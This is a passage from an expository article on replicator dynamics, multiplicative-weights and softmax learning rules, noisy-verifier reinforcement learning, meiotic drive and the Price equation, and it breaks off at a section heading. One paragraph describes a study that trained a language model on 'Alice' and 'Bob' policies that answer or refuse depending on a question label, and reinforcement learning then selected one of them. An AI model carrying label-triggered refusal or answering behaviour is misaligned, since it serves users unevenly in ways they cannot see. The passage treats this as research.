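Real learners take finite steps, and the replicator equation can be discretized in several ways. One update multiplies each weight by the exponential factor $e^{\eta f_i}$, and another uses the linear factor $1 + \eta f_i$. Both recover the replicator equation as $\eta \to 0$, but Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, found that they can behave very differently when $\eta$ is held constant.

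In a congestion game, players choose among resources whose cost rises with the number of people using them. In the simplest case, two players each choose one of two machines, and each player's cost is 0.5 when alone on a machine and 1 when sharing it. After each round, the linear rule multiplies the probability of a machine by $1 - \epsilon C$, where $C$ is its expected cost, and the exponential rule multiplies it by $(1-\epsilon)^C$. Palaiopanos and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to $1 - e^{-10}$, just below 1. If both players start with a probability of 0.6 on the first machine, the linear rule brings them almost exactly to the equilibrium of 0.5 in one step. Under the exponential rule, both players move away from the more crowded machine at the same time and overshoot the equilibrium. Their probability goes to 0.36, 0.70, 0.24 and 0.81, and ends up alternating permanently between about 0.145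 and 0.855.

The paper proves that the linear rule converges in every congestion game, at any constant step size that keeps the factors positive. The proof shows that the potential, a quantity that tracks the players' incentives, falls at every step. It uses an inequality that Baum and Eagon devised for fitting hidden Markov models.

The exponential rule can also become chaotic. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (Avramopoulos, 2014) considers a population split between two roads, one with a delay equal to its share of the traffic and the other with a delay ten times its share. At a step size of 5, the shares can repeat every three steps, and by a theorem of Li and Yorke, a one-dimensional rule with such a cycle also has chaotic paths. The paper also claims that the linear rule converges at every permitted step size in a class of games that includes zero-sum games with a unique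 solution. Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample, because discrete steps move its shares away from the even mixture. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (Avramopoulos, 2016) avoids this problem with a narrower theorem, which proves that evolutionarily stable states attract nearby populations under the linear rule if the step size is chosen suitably.

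*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) compares three rules that all have the replicator equation as their limit: a biological model of competition within a species, a model in which people imitate others who do better, and exponential weights. In a congestion game with two strategies, the biological model always converges. With large steps, imitation can converge, cycle or become chaotic, while exponential weights is fully chaotic.

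Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can also behave differently in discrete steps than in the continuous limit. Harper and Safyan find that in the continuous limit, momentum of strength $\beta$ changes only the speed of the replicator equation, multiplying it by $1/(1-\beta)$, or ten for the common setting of $\beta = 0.9$. In one of their simulations, a population that converged without momentum failed to converge with $\beta = 0.9$ and a step size of 0.01. It converged again when they cut the step size to 0.001.

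### Gradient ascent on softmax scores

Neural networks rarely store probabilities directly. A network that chooses among options usually gives each one a score $z_i$, which can be any number, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$x_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Multiplicative weights is very simple in this form, since it just adds $\eta f_i$ to each score. Gradient ascent on the expected payoff does something else. The slope of the expected payoff with respect to $z_i$ is $x_i(f_i - \bar f)$, so a score changes in proportion to the option's own share. Converting scores back into shares brings in the share a second time:

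$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\Bigl[x_i(f_i - \bar f) - \sum_j x_j^2 (f_j - \bar f)\Bigr].$$

Gradient ascent on the scores differs from the replicator equation with payoff as fitness. Suppose there are two options, and the better one has share $p$ and a payoff $\Delta$ higher than the other's. Under the replicator equation, its share grows at the rate $p(1-p)\Delta$. Under gradient ascent on the scores, its score rises at the rate $p(1-p)\Delta$ and the other score falls at the same rate, so its share grows at the rate $2p^2(1-p)^2\Delta$. The table gives both growth rates for $\Delta = 1$, along with the rate for ordinary gradient ascent on the shares, which is $\Delta/2$.

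| Share of the better option | Ordinary gradient on shares | Replicator equation | Gradient on softmax scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

At a share of 0.01, gradient ascent on scores is about fifty times slower than the replicator equation. Growing from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and 54 under gradient ascent. Using the natural gradient on the scores removes the extra factor and restores the replicator equation.

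Hennes and colleagues show how this slowness hurts a learner whose environment changes. In matching pennies, the learner wins 1 if its coin matches the opponent's and loses 1 otherwise. Here the learner also has a third action that always loses, and the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, gradient ascent has made tails so rare that its score barely moves, although tails now wins every round. The *regret* of gradient ascent, its shortfall from the best fixed action in hindsight, grows in proportion to the length of the game, while that of multiplicative weights stays constant.

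Neural Replicator Dynamics addresses this by changing one line of the standard algorithm so that the payoff advantage updates the score directly, not through the slope of the softmax. In the card game Goofspiel and two simplified forms of poker, it adapted faster than the standard algorithm when the rewards changed during training.

When two options are equally good, the replicator equation leaves the ratio of their shares unchanged. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that under gradient ascent on softmax scores, the ratio keeps shifting toward the option that starts with the larger share. The extra factor of the share again causes the difference.

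### Learning from trial and error

The derivations so far assume that the learner sees the payoff of every option. In reinforcement learning, it sees only the payoff of the option it tried. The economists Börgers and Sarin connected this kind of learning to the replicator equation in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997). They studied a version of a model that the psychologists Bush and Mosteller proposed in the 1950s. In this model, a person tries an option and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. The probability of choosing that option then moves part of the way towards 1, and it moves further when the payoff is higher.

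Suppose that trying option $i$ moves a fraction $\theta f_i$ of the other options' probability to it. Option $i$ is tried with probability $x_i$ and then gains $\theta f_i(1 - x_i)$. When another option $j$ is tried, option $i$ loses $\theta f_j x_i$. The expected change in $x_i$ is therefore $\theta x_i(f_i - \bar f)$, which is one small replicator step. Any single learner's path is random, but Börgers and Sarin show that, under stated conditions, the randomness averages out as the steps shrink and the learner follows the replicator equation. In their model, the types are the actions open to one person, and the population shares are that person's probabilities of choosing them.

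Modern algorithms face the same randomness. To estimate payoffs without bias from the options it happens to try, a learner divides each observed payoff by the probability of trying that option. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that the softmax rule has an extra factor of the option's share, which cancels this division, but the replicator version does not. The replicator version therefore multiplies the payoff of an option with probability 0.01 by 100 whenever the learner tries it. It revives rare options faster, but its updates are much noisier. Morrill and colleagues therefore cap the correction, which gives a range of rules between the two.

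Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on a mixture of two policies for answering multiple-choice questions. "Alice" answers correctly when a question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Each reply begins with the policy's name, so the types are visible in the output. After this training, the model used each name about half the time. The team then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only. The probability of Alice rose to almost 1. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were the same apart from the label. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. These results are consistent with training that changes the shares of existing policies and leaves the policies themselves mostly unchanged. The team designed the model to behave this way,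 so the experiment shows that such selection can occur, but not that it is common in ordinary training.

### Training on noisy verifiable rewards

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed use of these equations for language models. It covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model answers a question and a program called the verifier gives the answer a reward of 1 or 0, for example by running tests on code. GRPO, a popular algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then raises the probability of answers with above-average rewards. Verifiers make mistakes, and the paper examines whether these mistakes only slow learning down (its rate) or change its outcome (its fate).

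Rad and colleagues group the possible answers to a question into "reasoning modes", which are recurring ways of solving it. Each mode has a softmax score, and its share is the probability that the model uses it. The verifier accepts correct answers with one probability and incorrect answers with another. Youden's index, $J$, is the first probability minus the second. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, one that guesses has $J = 0$, and a negative $J$ means that wrong answers pass more often than right ones.

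Let $b$ be the total share of the incorrect modes, $y_i$ the shares within the correct group and $w_j$ the shares within the incorrect group. For small steps and averages over many samples, the model gives

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,\bigl[b(1-b)\bigr]^2\Bigl(\sum_i y_i^2 + \sum_j w_j^2\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma(b)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With one correct and one incorrect mode, the last bracket equals 2, and the formula is the softmax rate derived above with a payoff gap of $J/\sigma$. Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone decides whether incorrect answers die out or take over.

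Because of the squared factor, plain GRPO does not follow the replicator equation with reward advantage as fitness, although Rad and colleagues compare it to natural selection. They recover that equation by adding a Kullback-Leibler penalty for moving away from the current policy, as in the derivation at the start of this section. In practice, engineers often penalise distance from a fixed reference model instead. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, this penalty holds $b$ at a value strictly between 0 and 1.

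This difference affects diversity. In the model, the correct mode with the largest initial share eventually crowds out the other correct modes, as in the theorem by Barzdukas and colleagues. Under the replicator equation, equally rewarded modes would keep their relative shares, so the loss of variety comes from the softmax rule and not from selection as biologists define it. In both the model and the replicator equation, a way of reasoning that starts with zero probability can never appear.

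To test the predictions, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems and evaluated it on 594 others. They sampled eight answers per problem, flipped the verifier's verdicts at random to produce each error rate, trained for 1,410 steps and repeated every setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the evaluation problems on the first attempt.

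| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results agree well with the prediction about the sign of $J$. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive, hardly changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was only slightly negative. Truncation may explain part of the collapse, because failing models can produce longer answers and the software gives no reward to answers it cuts off.

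The evidence for "rate, not fate" is weaker. After 1,410 steps the noisy runs were still behind the clean one, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where the curves would end. Even in the model, the slowdown from noise is not constant. The paper estimates that a verifier with $J = 0.5$ needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. With equal error rates of 25%, its equation gives half the speed when $b$ is 0.5, but when $b$ falls to 0.01, learning is about nine times slower than with a perfect verifier.

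The two rows with $J = 0.3$ show that the kind of error also matters, since the result is better when the verifier rejects right answers than when it accepts wrong ones. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to the model's late-stage rates, but those rates are better for a verifier that never rejects a right answer. The division by $\sigma$ explains the difference better. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, rewards vary much less when the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so the same $J$ produces a learning signal more than twice as large.

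A more serious limitation is that the experiment flips verdicts independently at random, while real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes. Suppose one faulty way of writing a program always passes the tests. Its payoff is as high as that of a correct method, so selection does not favor the correct method over it, even if $J$ is well above zero on average. If the faulty method starts out more common than the correct ones, the softmax rule increases its share relative to theirs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, likewise warns that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

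Other experiments give conflicting results on how much noise training can tolerate. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes earlier findings of robustness mainly to training labels that were assumed to be wrong but were in fact correct. It reports that refinements such as adaptive clipping did no better than basic GRPO when the labels were truly wrong. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which presents experiments on code and scientific reasoning, has a more optimistic title. The sign rule follows from the model when errors are random, but it does not determine what happens when they are systematic.

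The types in *Rate or Fate?* are ways of answering a question, and a type's share is the probability of answering in that way. Neurons and attention heads have no shares. The paper's model also gives each type a score that can change independently, whereas in a real network the scores for every question depend on the same weights. A training step that favours one way of reasoning on one problem therefore also changes the probabilities of other ways of reasoning on other problems, and the equation for a single question omits those effects.

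## When selection improves the whole and when it does not

Under the replicator equation, a population can get steadily fitter, cycle through the same mixes of types, or get less fit every generation. The outcome depends on how the types affect one another's fitness.

### Shared interests and rock-paper-scissors

Suppose members of a population meet at random in pairs, and type $i$ gets a payoff $a_{ij}$ from meeting type $j$. A type's fitness is its average payoff over everyone it may meet. Payoffs are *symmetric* if $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$, so that both partners always get the same payoff. An organism's two copies of a gene are partners of this kind because it makes no difference which parent supplied which variant (Sigmund 1984, *A Survey of Replicator Equations*).

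With symmetric payoffs, mean fitness rises until the shares stop changing. Hofbauer and Sigmund add that a mixture attracts nearby populations exactly when it is a strict local maximum of mean fitness. A local maximum may be far lower than the highest one. Suppose organisms with two copies of variant A have fitness 1, those with two copies of B have fitness 2, and those with one of each have fitness 0.5. If A's share starts above 0.75, B dies out because most B copies are paired with an A. The population ends up half as fit as one made up only of B.

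In rock-paper-scissors one player's gain is the other's loss, so mean fitness is zero whatever share of the population plays each strategy. When most of the population plays rock, paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again. Under the continuous replicator equation the shares follow a closed loop, and each strategy's share averages one third over a full cycle.

The loops close only if gains and losses balance exactly. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem by Christopher Zeeman for the general game, in which the wins and losses can all differ in size. If the product of the three winning payoffs exceeds the product of the three losses, the shares spiral in to a fixed mixture. If it is smaller, they spiral outwards and repeatedly pass close to each corner of the triangle in turn, where two of the three strategies are nearly extinct.

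Mean fitness can also fall on the way to its maximum. In a *hypercycle*, a model of early chemical evolution, each kind of molecule helps the next kind in a ring to copy itself. With three kinds that help at equal rates, the shares converge on the even mixture, where mean fitness is highest. (*Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems* (2026) shows that the resting point and the maximum coincide in this model only if the rates are equal.) But if the shares start at 0.3, 0.69 and 0.01, mean fitness falls at first, because the second kind displaces the first, which it needs to copy itself.

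### A test for hill-climbing

When the payoffs are the slopes of a single function, the replicator equation is the natural gradient of that function and always climbs it. Hofbauer and Sigmund give a test for whether such a function exists. For every three types $i$, $j$ and $k$,

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}+\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_k}+\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_k}+\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_j}+\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

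Each term is the effect of one type's share on another type's fitness, and the two sides go round the three types in opposite directions. If every pair of types affects each other equally, so that $\partial f_i/\partial x_j = \partial f_j/\partial x_i$, the terms cancel in pairs and the fitness functions pass the test. The test is slightly looser than this symmetry because adding the same amount to every type's fitness does not change how the shares evolve.

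Rock-paper-scissors does not satisfy the equation. Paper lowers rock's fitness, scissors lower paper's and rock lowers scissors', so the left side is −3, while the right side is +3. Switching repeatedly to the strategy that beats the current one leads back to the starting strategy, so no single quantity can increase at every switch.

Most research assumes a fixed table of payoffs, and *On Zero-sum Game Representation for Replicator Dynamics* (2025) notes that the analysis becomes much harder when the table itself depends on the shares. The test still applies in that case. A population with only two types always passes it, so some function always rises, though that function may have little to do with how well the population is doing.

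### A gene that spreads while fitness falls

Normally, a parent with two different variants of a gene passes each to half of its offspring. In *meiotic drive*, one variant reaches more than half. Suppose a parent with one copy of such a variant, D, and one copy of the ordinary variant, d, passes D to 90% of its offspring. Suppose also that organisms with two copies of D have fitness 0.6, and all others have fitness 1.

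Let $x$ be the share of D. If mating is random, a fraction $x^2$ of organisms have two copies of D, $2x(1-x)$ have one and $(1-x)^2$ have none. D's contribution to the next generation is $0.6x^2$ from the first group and $0.9 \times 2x(1-x)$ from the second. Dividing by $x$ gives the fitness of D, and the same steps give the fitness of d:

$$f_D = 1.8 - 1.2x, \qquad f_d = 1 - 0.8x, \qquad \bar f = 1 - 0.4x^2 .$$

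The difference between the first two is $0.8 - 0.4x$, which is positive for every share $x$, so D always spreads. Mean fitness falls as D spreads.

| Generation | Share of D | Fitness of D | Fitness of d | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

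With fair inheritance, D would have fitness $1 - 0.4x$ and d would have fitness 1, so D would die out. A mixed organism would give each of its two variants a payoff of 1. Biased inheritance instead gives D a payoff of 1.8 and d a payoff of 0.2. The total payoff and the organism's health are unchanged, but the payoffs are no longer symmetric.

There are only two types here, so selection must increase some function. Its slope must equal the fitness difference, $0.8 - 0.4x$, so the function is $V = 0.8x - 0.2x^2$. It rises from 0 to 0.6 as D takes over. Because $V$ measures only D's advantage over d, its rise doesn't mean the organisms are getting healthier.

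*Mendel's First Law* (Veller 2022) uses the general form of this model, in which a mixed parent passes D to a fraction $(1+\delta)/2$ of its offspring and two copies of D reduce fitness by $s$. If $\delta < s$, D's share settles at $\delta/s$. Otherwise, D takes over completely, as it does in the example, where $\delta = 0.8$ and $s = 0.4$. If two copies were lethal instead ($s = 1$), D's share would settle at 0.8 and mean fitness at 0.36, which is lower than the 0.6 that results when D takes over in the example.

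House mice carry a drive gene complex called the *t* haplotype. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) reports that males with one copy pass it to as many as 90% of their offspring, and that in most variants embryos with two copies die. A model based on these facts alone predicts a *t* frequency of 0.33, but field studies usually find 0.05 to 0.15. In a barn near Zurich, the frequency fell over five and a half years. The paper's simulations suggest that females mating with several males could explain the decline, because sperm from *t* carriers compete badly with other males' sperm. Similarly, *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize* describes a chromosome variant that gets into 62–79% of the ovules of plants with one copy, yet its frequency in natural populations is at most 33%.

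Selection on the rest of the genome also opposes the drive. A gene on another chromosome gains nothing from the drive but shares the resulting loss of fitness, so selection favours variants of that gene that restore fair inheritance. Veller finds that suppressors can also arise on the driver's own chromosome, where they have a further advantage because the driver would otherwise displace the variant they are inherited with.

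### One loss for every part

A part of a neural network could spread at the network's expense only if it had some way to grow that did not depend on the network's performance. Biased inheritance gives D such a way to grow.

Suppose that a network has parts with adjustable sizes $x_i$ and that one loss $L$ scores the whole network. Take a part's fitness to be the rate at which the loss falls as the part grows, $f_i = -\partial L/\partial x_i$. The effect of part $j$ on the fitness of part $i$ is then

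$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i},$$

because the order of differentiation makes no difference for a smooth function. Every pair of parts therefore affects each other equally, which is the standard condition for a set of directions to be a gradient, as *Riemannian game dynamics* (2016) notes. The function being climbed is minus the loss itself, whereas in the drive example it was $V$.

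Under gradient flow, each size changes at the rate $f_i$, and the training loss changes at the rate $-\sum_i f_i^2$. If the sizes are shares that follow the replicator equation, the loss changes at a rate equal to minus the variance in fitness. Neither rate of change in the loss can be positive, so no part can grow in a way that raises the loss, however the designer divides the network into parts.

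Parts can still drive one another out. Suppose that the correct output is 1 on each of two training examples. Part A, with size $a$, adds $a$ to the output on the first example only, and part B, with size $b$, adds $b$ on both. With squared errors,

$$L = \tfrac12(1-a-b)^2 + \tfrac12(1-b)^2 .$$

Let A start at size 1 and B at 0, so that the network has the first example right and the second wrong.

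| Time | Size of A | Size of B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B grows because it reduces the error on the second example. It then makes A redundant on the first, where the two together overshoot, and A shrinks to nothing. B replaces A because it is a better substitute, and the loss falls throughout. A biologist who saw only the sizes might mistake this for a harmful invader wiping out a useful resident. So evidence that one part of a network has displaced another is not evidence that their interests conflict.

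### Genes that share a payoff

The closest biological counterpart is a model that treats sexual reproduction as a repeated game. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues present it in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012) and *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014). The players are genes, each at its own place (or *locus*) on the chromosomes. A player's strategies are the variants of that gene, and the probability of a strategy is the variant's share in the population. All players receive the same payoff, the fitness of the resulting organism.

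The model assumes an infinite population, random mating and one copy of each gene per organism. Each offspring takes each gene from either parent with equal probability, which rules out drive. Selection is weak, meaning that all fitnesses lie within a small distance $s$ of 1. Write the fitness of an organism with variant $i$ of the first gene and $j$ of the second as $1 + s\Delta_{ij}$, and let $y_j$ be the share of variant $j$. If the two genes are statistically independent, the share of variant $i$ becomes

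$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,(1 + s\,m_i)}{1 + s\,\bar m}, \qquad m_i = \sum_j y_j \Delta_{ij},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of $m_i$ over the variants. This is multiplicative weights with the linear factor. A variant spreads if it works well on average with the partners it meets, a quality that Chastain and colleagues call *mixability*. They propose this as an explanation of what sex is for, since sex breaks up the best combinations but rewards variants that do well in many of them.

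Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, illustrate the update with two genes. The first has three variants, and the second has two, b1 and b2, with shares of 0.4 and 0.6.

| Variant | Fitness with b1 | Fitness with b2 | Average fitness | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| a2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
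| a3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The example also shows a gap in the proof. The two genes start independent, but after one generation the combination of a1 and b1 has a share of 0.094, rather than the 0.088 expected under independence, so the formula is no longer exact at the second step. Chastain and colleagues rely on a theorem that weak selection keeps the genes nearly independent, but Meir and Parkes point out that the theorem requires recombination to be frequent enough relative to selection. They repair the result by averaging each variant's fitness over the variants it actually occurs with. The update is then exact for any strength of selection and any number of genes. However, it gives only the shares of single variants, not of combinations, and running a separate copy of the algorithm at each gene can lead to a different outcome from that of the real population.

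Chastain and colleagues prove that each gene does almost as well over time as if it had used its best single variant from the start. A second criticism, from Meir and Parkes, is that this holds for any population that settles where no single change would help, however unfit it is, so the outcome can be as bad as the worst local maximum. In their simulations with random fitness tables of eight variants by five, most populations did not reach the best combination. Stronger selection made them settle faster but did not improve where they ended up.

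The 2012 paper also proves that the game has a huge number of equilibria in which many variants survive, and suggests that little diversity is therefore lost. But populations rarely reach these equilibria. Meir and Parkes note that under weak selection, the population almost always converges on a single combination.

In *Game changing mutation*, Edhan and Hellman (2025) object that Chastain and colleagues had shown neither that the population converges nor that its fitness keeps rising. Edhan and Hellman prove both for a continuous-time version of the model in which the genes stay independent. The variants at each locus follow their own replicator equation, and together their frequencies change in the direction that increases mean fitness fastest, until one combination of variants remains. In this model a new mutation adds a strategy to the game, and it changes the population permanently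 only if the old resting point is no longer an equilibrium.

Edhan, Hellman and Nehama (2021), in *Making the most of potential*, prove a version of this result for separate generations. If every player uses linear multiplicative weights in a game with a common payoff, the payoff never falls, even though no player considers what the others are about to do. The two papers differ on where convergence can fail. Meir and Parkes cite examples of populations that never settle as a warning about sexual reproduction in general. Edhan and colleagues prove convergence for organisms with one copy of each gene, and limit the exception to organisms with two copies in which variants at different loci are correlated.

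This work supports the shared-loss argument, since many separate learners that share a payoff together increase it, at least to a local maximum. But if a locus corresponds to a part of a network, the competing types are the alternative settings of that part, and the parts share a payoff rather than compete. A population contains all the variants at once, in measurable proportions, whereas a network has only one setting of each part at a time.

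### Exceptions to the shared-loss argument

Training takes finite steps, and a step that is too long can raise the loss. In the example with parts A and B, a step size of 1 leaves the loss at 0.5 after the first step, then raises it to 1 and then 2.5, as both parts overshoot by more each time. Engineers also estimate each slope from a small batch of examples, so a step that lowers the loss on the batch can raise it on the rest of the data. With small enough steps, these errors average out and the loss tends downwards, but it may rise at any particular step.

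Momentum can carry the parameters past the bottom of a valley and some way up the other side. It can also change the long-run outcome. Harper and Safyan found that it turns the closed loops of rock-paper-scissors into paths that either converge on the even mixture or move out to the edge, depending on its strength and how it enters the update. Neither effect gives any part interests of its own. Overshooting comes from the update step, and a smaller step or weaker momentum removes it.

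Conflict can arise when different parts follow different losses. Suppose that part A has the loss $ab$ and part B has the loss $-ab$, so that whatever helps one hurts the other. Gradient flow then gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a,$$

and the two sizes go round in a circle for ever. Engineers set up this kind of conflict on purpose in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake images and another learns to detect them. Using several scores is not enough to create it. If the engineers add the scores together and every part follows the slope of the total, there is one loss again and the argument holds.

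The same problem arises when several learners share an environment. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) proves that the replicator equation moves each player in the direction of steepest increase in that player's own payoff, which may not benefit the group. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, when two populations play against each other, the only states that attract all nearby ones are those where each population uses a single strategy and would do strictly worse with any other. The players' interests do not conflict when their payoffs are proportional, apart from terms that do not affect the choice of strategy, because both players then climb the same function.

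Blocked gradients are a less obvious exception. Training software lets engineers treat part of a calculation as fixed, so that the update ignores one of the ways a parameter affects the loss. This is common in reinforcement learning, where a network learns to predict future reward by comparing its predictions for successive situations. Suppose a single weight $w$ gives the predictions $w$ and $2w$ for two situations, the first always leads to the second, and there is never any reward, so the right value of $w$ is zero. Training moves the first prediction towards 0.9 times the second, the usual discount for delay, and treats the second as fixed. If $w$ is 1, the target is 1.8 and the gap is 0.8. A step of size 0.1 raises $w$ to 1.08, but it also raises the target to 1.944, so the gap widens to 0.864. The weight grows without limit, although each update would reduce the error if the target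 stayed fixed. An update that accounted for the effect of $w$ on both predictions would shrink the gap.

Finally, the argument covers only the loss used in training, which is an average. Suppose that a network's output is a single weight, and that nine of ten training examples have a target of 1 and the tenth has a target of 0. Training moves the weight from 0 to 0.9, which reduces the average squared error from 0.9 to 0.09 but raises the error on the tenth example from 0 to 0.81. If the tenth example were missing from the training data, training would move the weight to 1, and the loss would not include the error on that example. Similarly, a part of a network can spread if it reduces the loss, even if it does damage that the loss does not measure.

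## The Price equation applied to learning

The replicator equation tracks the shares of competing types, but biologists often want to know how the average of a trait such as height changes, and how much of that change comes from selection. In 1970 George Price published a formula for both. Frank derives his common formula for natural selection and machine learning from Price's. His derivation starts with a population of competing types and ends with a rule that also describes a single neural network, so at some step it must stop depending on a population.

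### The change in an average

Let type $i$ have share $x_i$ and trait value $z_i$, so that the average trait is $\bar z = \sum_i x_i z_i$. With primes for the values afterwards, the change in the average is, by definition,

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i x_i' z_i' - \sum_i x_i z_i .$$

Subtracting $\sum_i x_i' z_i$ from the first sum and adding it back splits the change into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar z = \underbrace{\sum_i (x_i' - x_i)\,z_i}_{\text{selection}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i x_i'\,(z_i' - z_i)}_{\text{transmission}} .$$

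The selection term is the change that the new shares would have produced if every type had kept its old trait value. The transmission term covers changes in the trait values themselves. Write $w_i = x_i'/x_i$ for a type's relative fitness, the factor by which its share multiplies. Relative fitness always averages one, so the selection term equals the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when types with high trait values tend to have high fitness. This gives the usual form of the *Price equation*:

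$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

*The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) applies the equation to buying an apple, which involves no reproduction. A shop has three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A customer handles all three, which lowers the quality of each by 0.05, and buys the best one. If the shop's apples are the old population and the purchased apple is the new one, the relative fitnesses are 3, 0 and 0. Selection raises average quality by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9, and transmission lowers it by 0.05.

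Applying the Price equation requires a mapping that specifies which members of the new population descend from which members of the old. Descendants are always classed by their ancestor's label. If people in the 160 cm class have a child who grows to 170 cm, the child still counts towards the 160 cm class, and the extra height goes into the transmission term. Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, shows how much freedom there is in choosing the mapping. An analyst studying travel habits could trace today's train passengers to the earlier passengers who recruited them, or trace everyone to their mothers, and each choice would divide the change differently between selection and transmission. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* treats the need for such a mapping as a limit on the equation's scope.

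For a neural network, the selection and transmission terms in the Price equation depend on how descendants and shares are defined. In the earlier two-weight example of gradient descent, one step changed the weights from 1 and 1 to 0.4 and −0.2. If each weight is its own descendant and makes up half of the population before and after the step, both relative fitnesses are 1, the selection term is zero, and transmission accounts for the whole fall in the average weight from 1 to 0.1. If a weight's share is instead its fraction of the total absolute size, the shares go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.67 and 0.33, and selection appears to favour the first weight. Both accounts satisfy the Price equation exactly for the same training step.

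### From covariance to a learning rule

In Frank's derivation, the types are complete lists of parameters, $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and so on, each with a share of the population. With a single parameter, he fits a straight line to relative fitness by least squares. If $f$ is the slope of the line, the selection term becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) = f\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

For example, four individuals with traits 1, 1, 0 and 0 and fitnesses 2, 2, 1 and 1 have a mean fitness of 1.5 and relative fitnesses of 1.33, 1.33, 0.67 and 0.67. The slope of relative fitness on the trait is 0.67, and the variance of the trait is 0.25. Their product, 0.17, is the change in the mean trait, which rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

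With several parameters, the variance becomes a matrix $M$ of their variances and covariances, and $f$ becomes a list of slopes, each taken with the other parameters held fixed. The selection term is then $Mf$, a result biologists call the Lande equation. Suppose two traits each have variance 1, their covariance is 0.5, and only the first affects fitness, with slope 0.1. The first trait's average then rises by 0.1 and the second's by 0.05, because individuals with more of the first trait also tend to have more of the second. A trait that does not vary cannot respond to selection, however steep its slope.

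Frank treats the transmission term in a similar way. Because relative fitness averages one, this term equals $\mathrm{Cov}(w,\Delta\theta) + \mathrm{E}(\Delta\theta)$. He rewrites the covariance as $C\beta$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the parameter changes and $\beta$ is the list of slopes of fitness on those changes, and he writes $\gamma$ for the average change. The sum $C\beta + \gamma$ is the bias, $b$. In the apple example $\gamma$ is −0.05 and $C\beta$ is zero, because handling damages every apple equally. Finally he adds a noise term $\xi$ with a mean of zero:

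$$\Delta\bar\theta = Mf + b + \xi .$$

This is the force-metric-bias law, with $f$ as the force and $M$ as the metric. The Price equation is exact and already accounts for all of the change, so the noise term $\xi$ has to be added separately. The other terms then represent expected changes, and $\xi$ is the difference between the actual change and their sum.

### Where the population drops out

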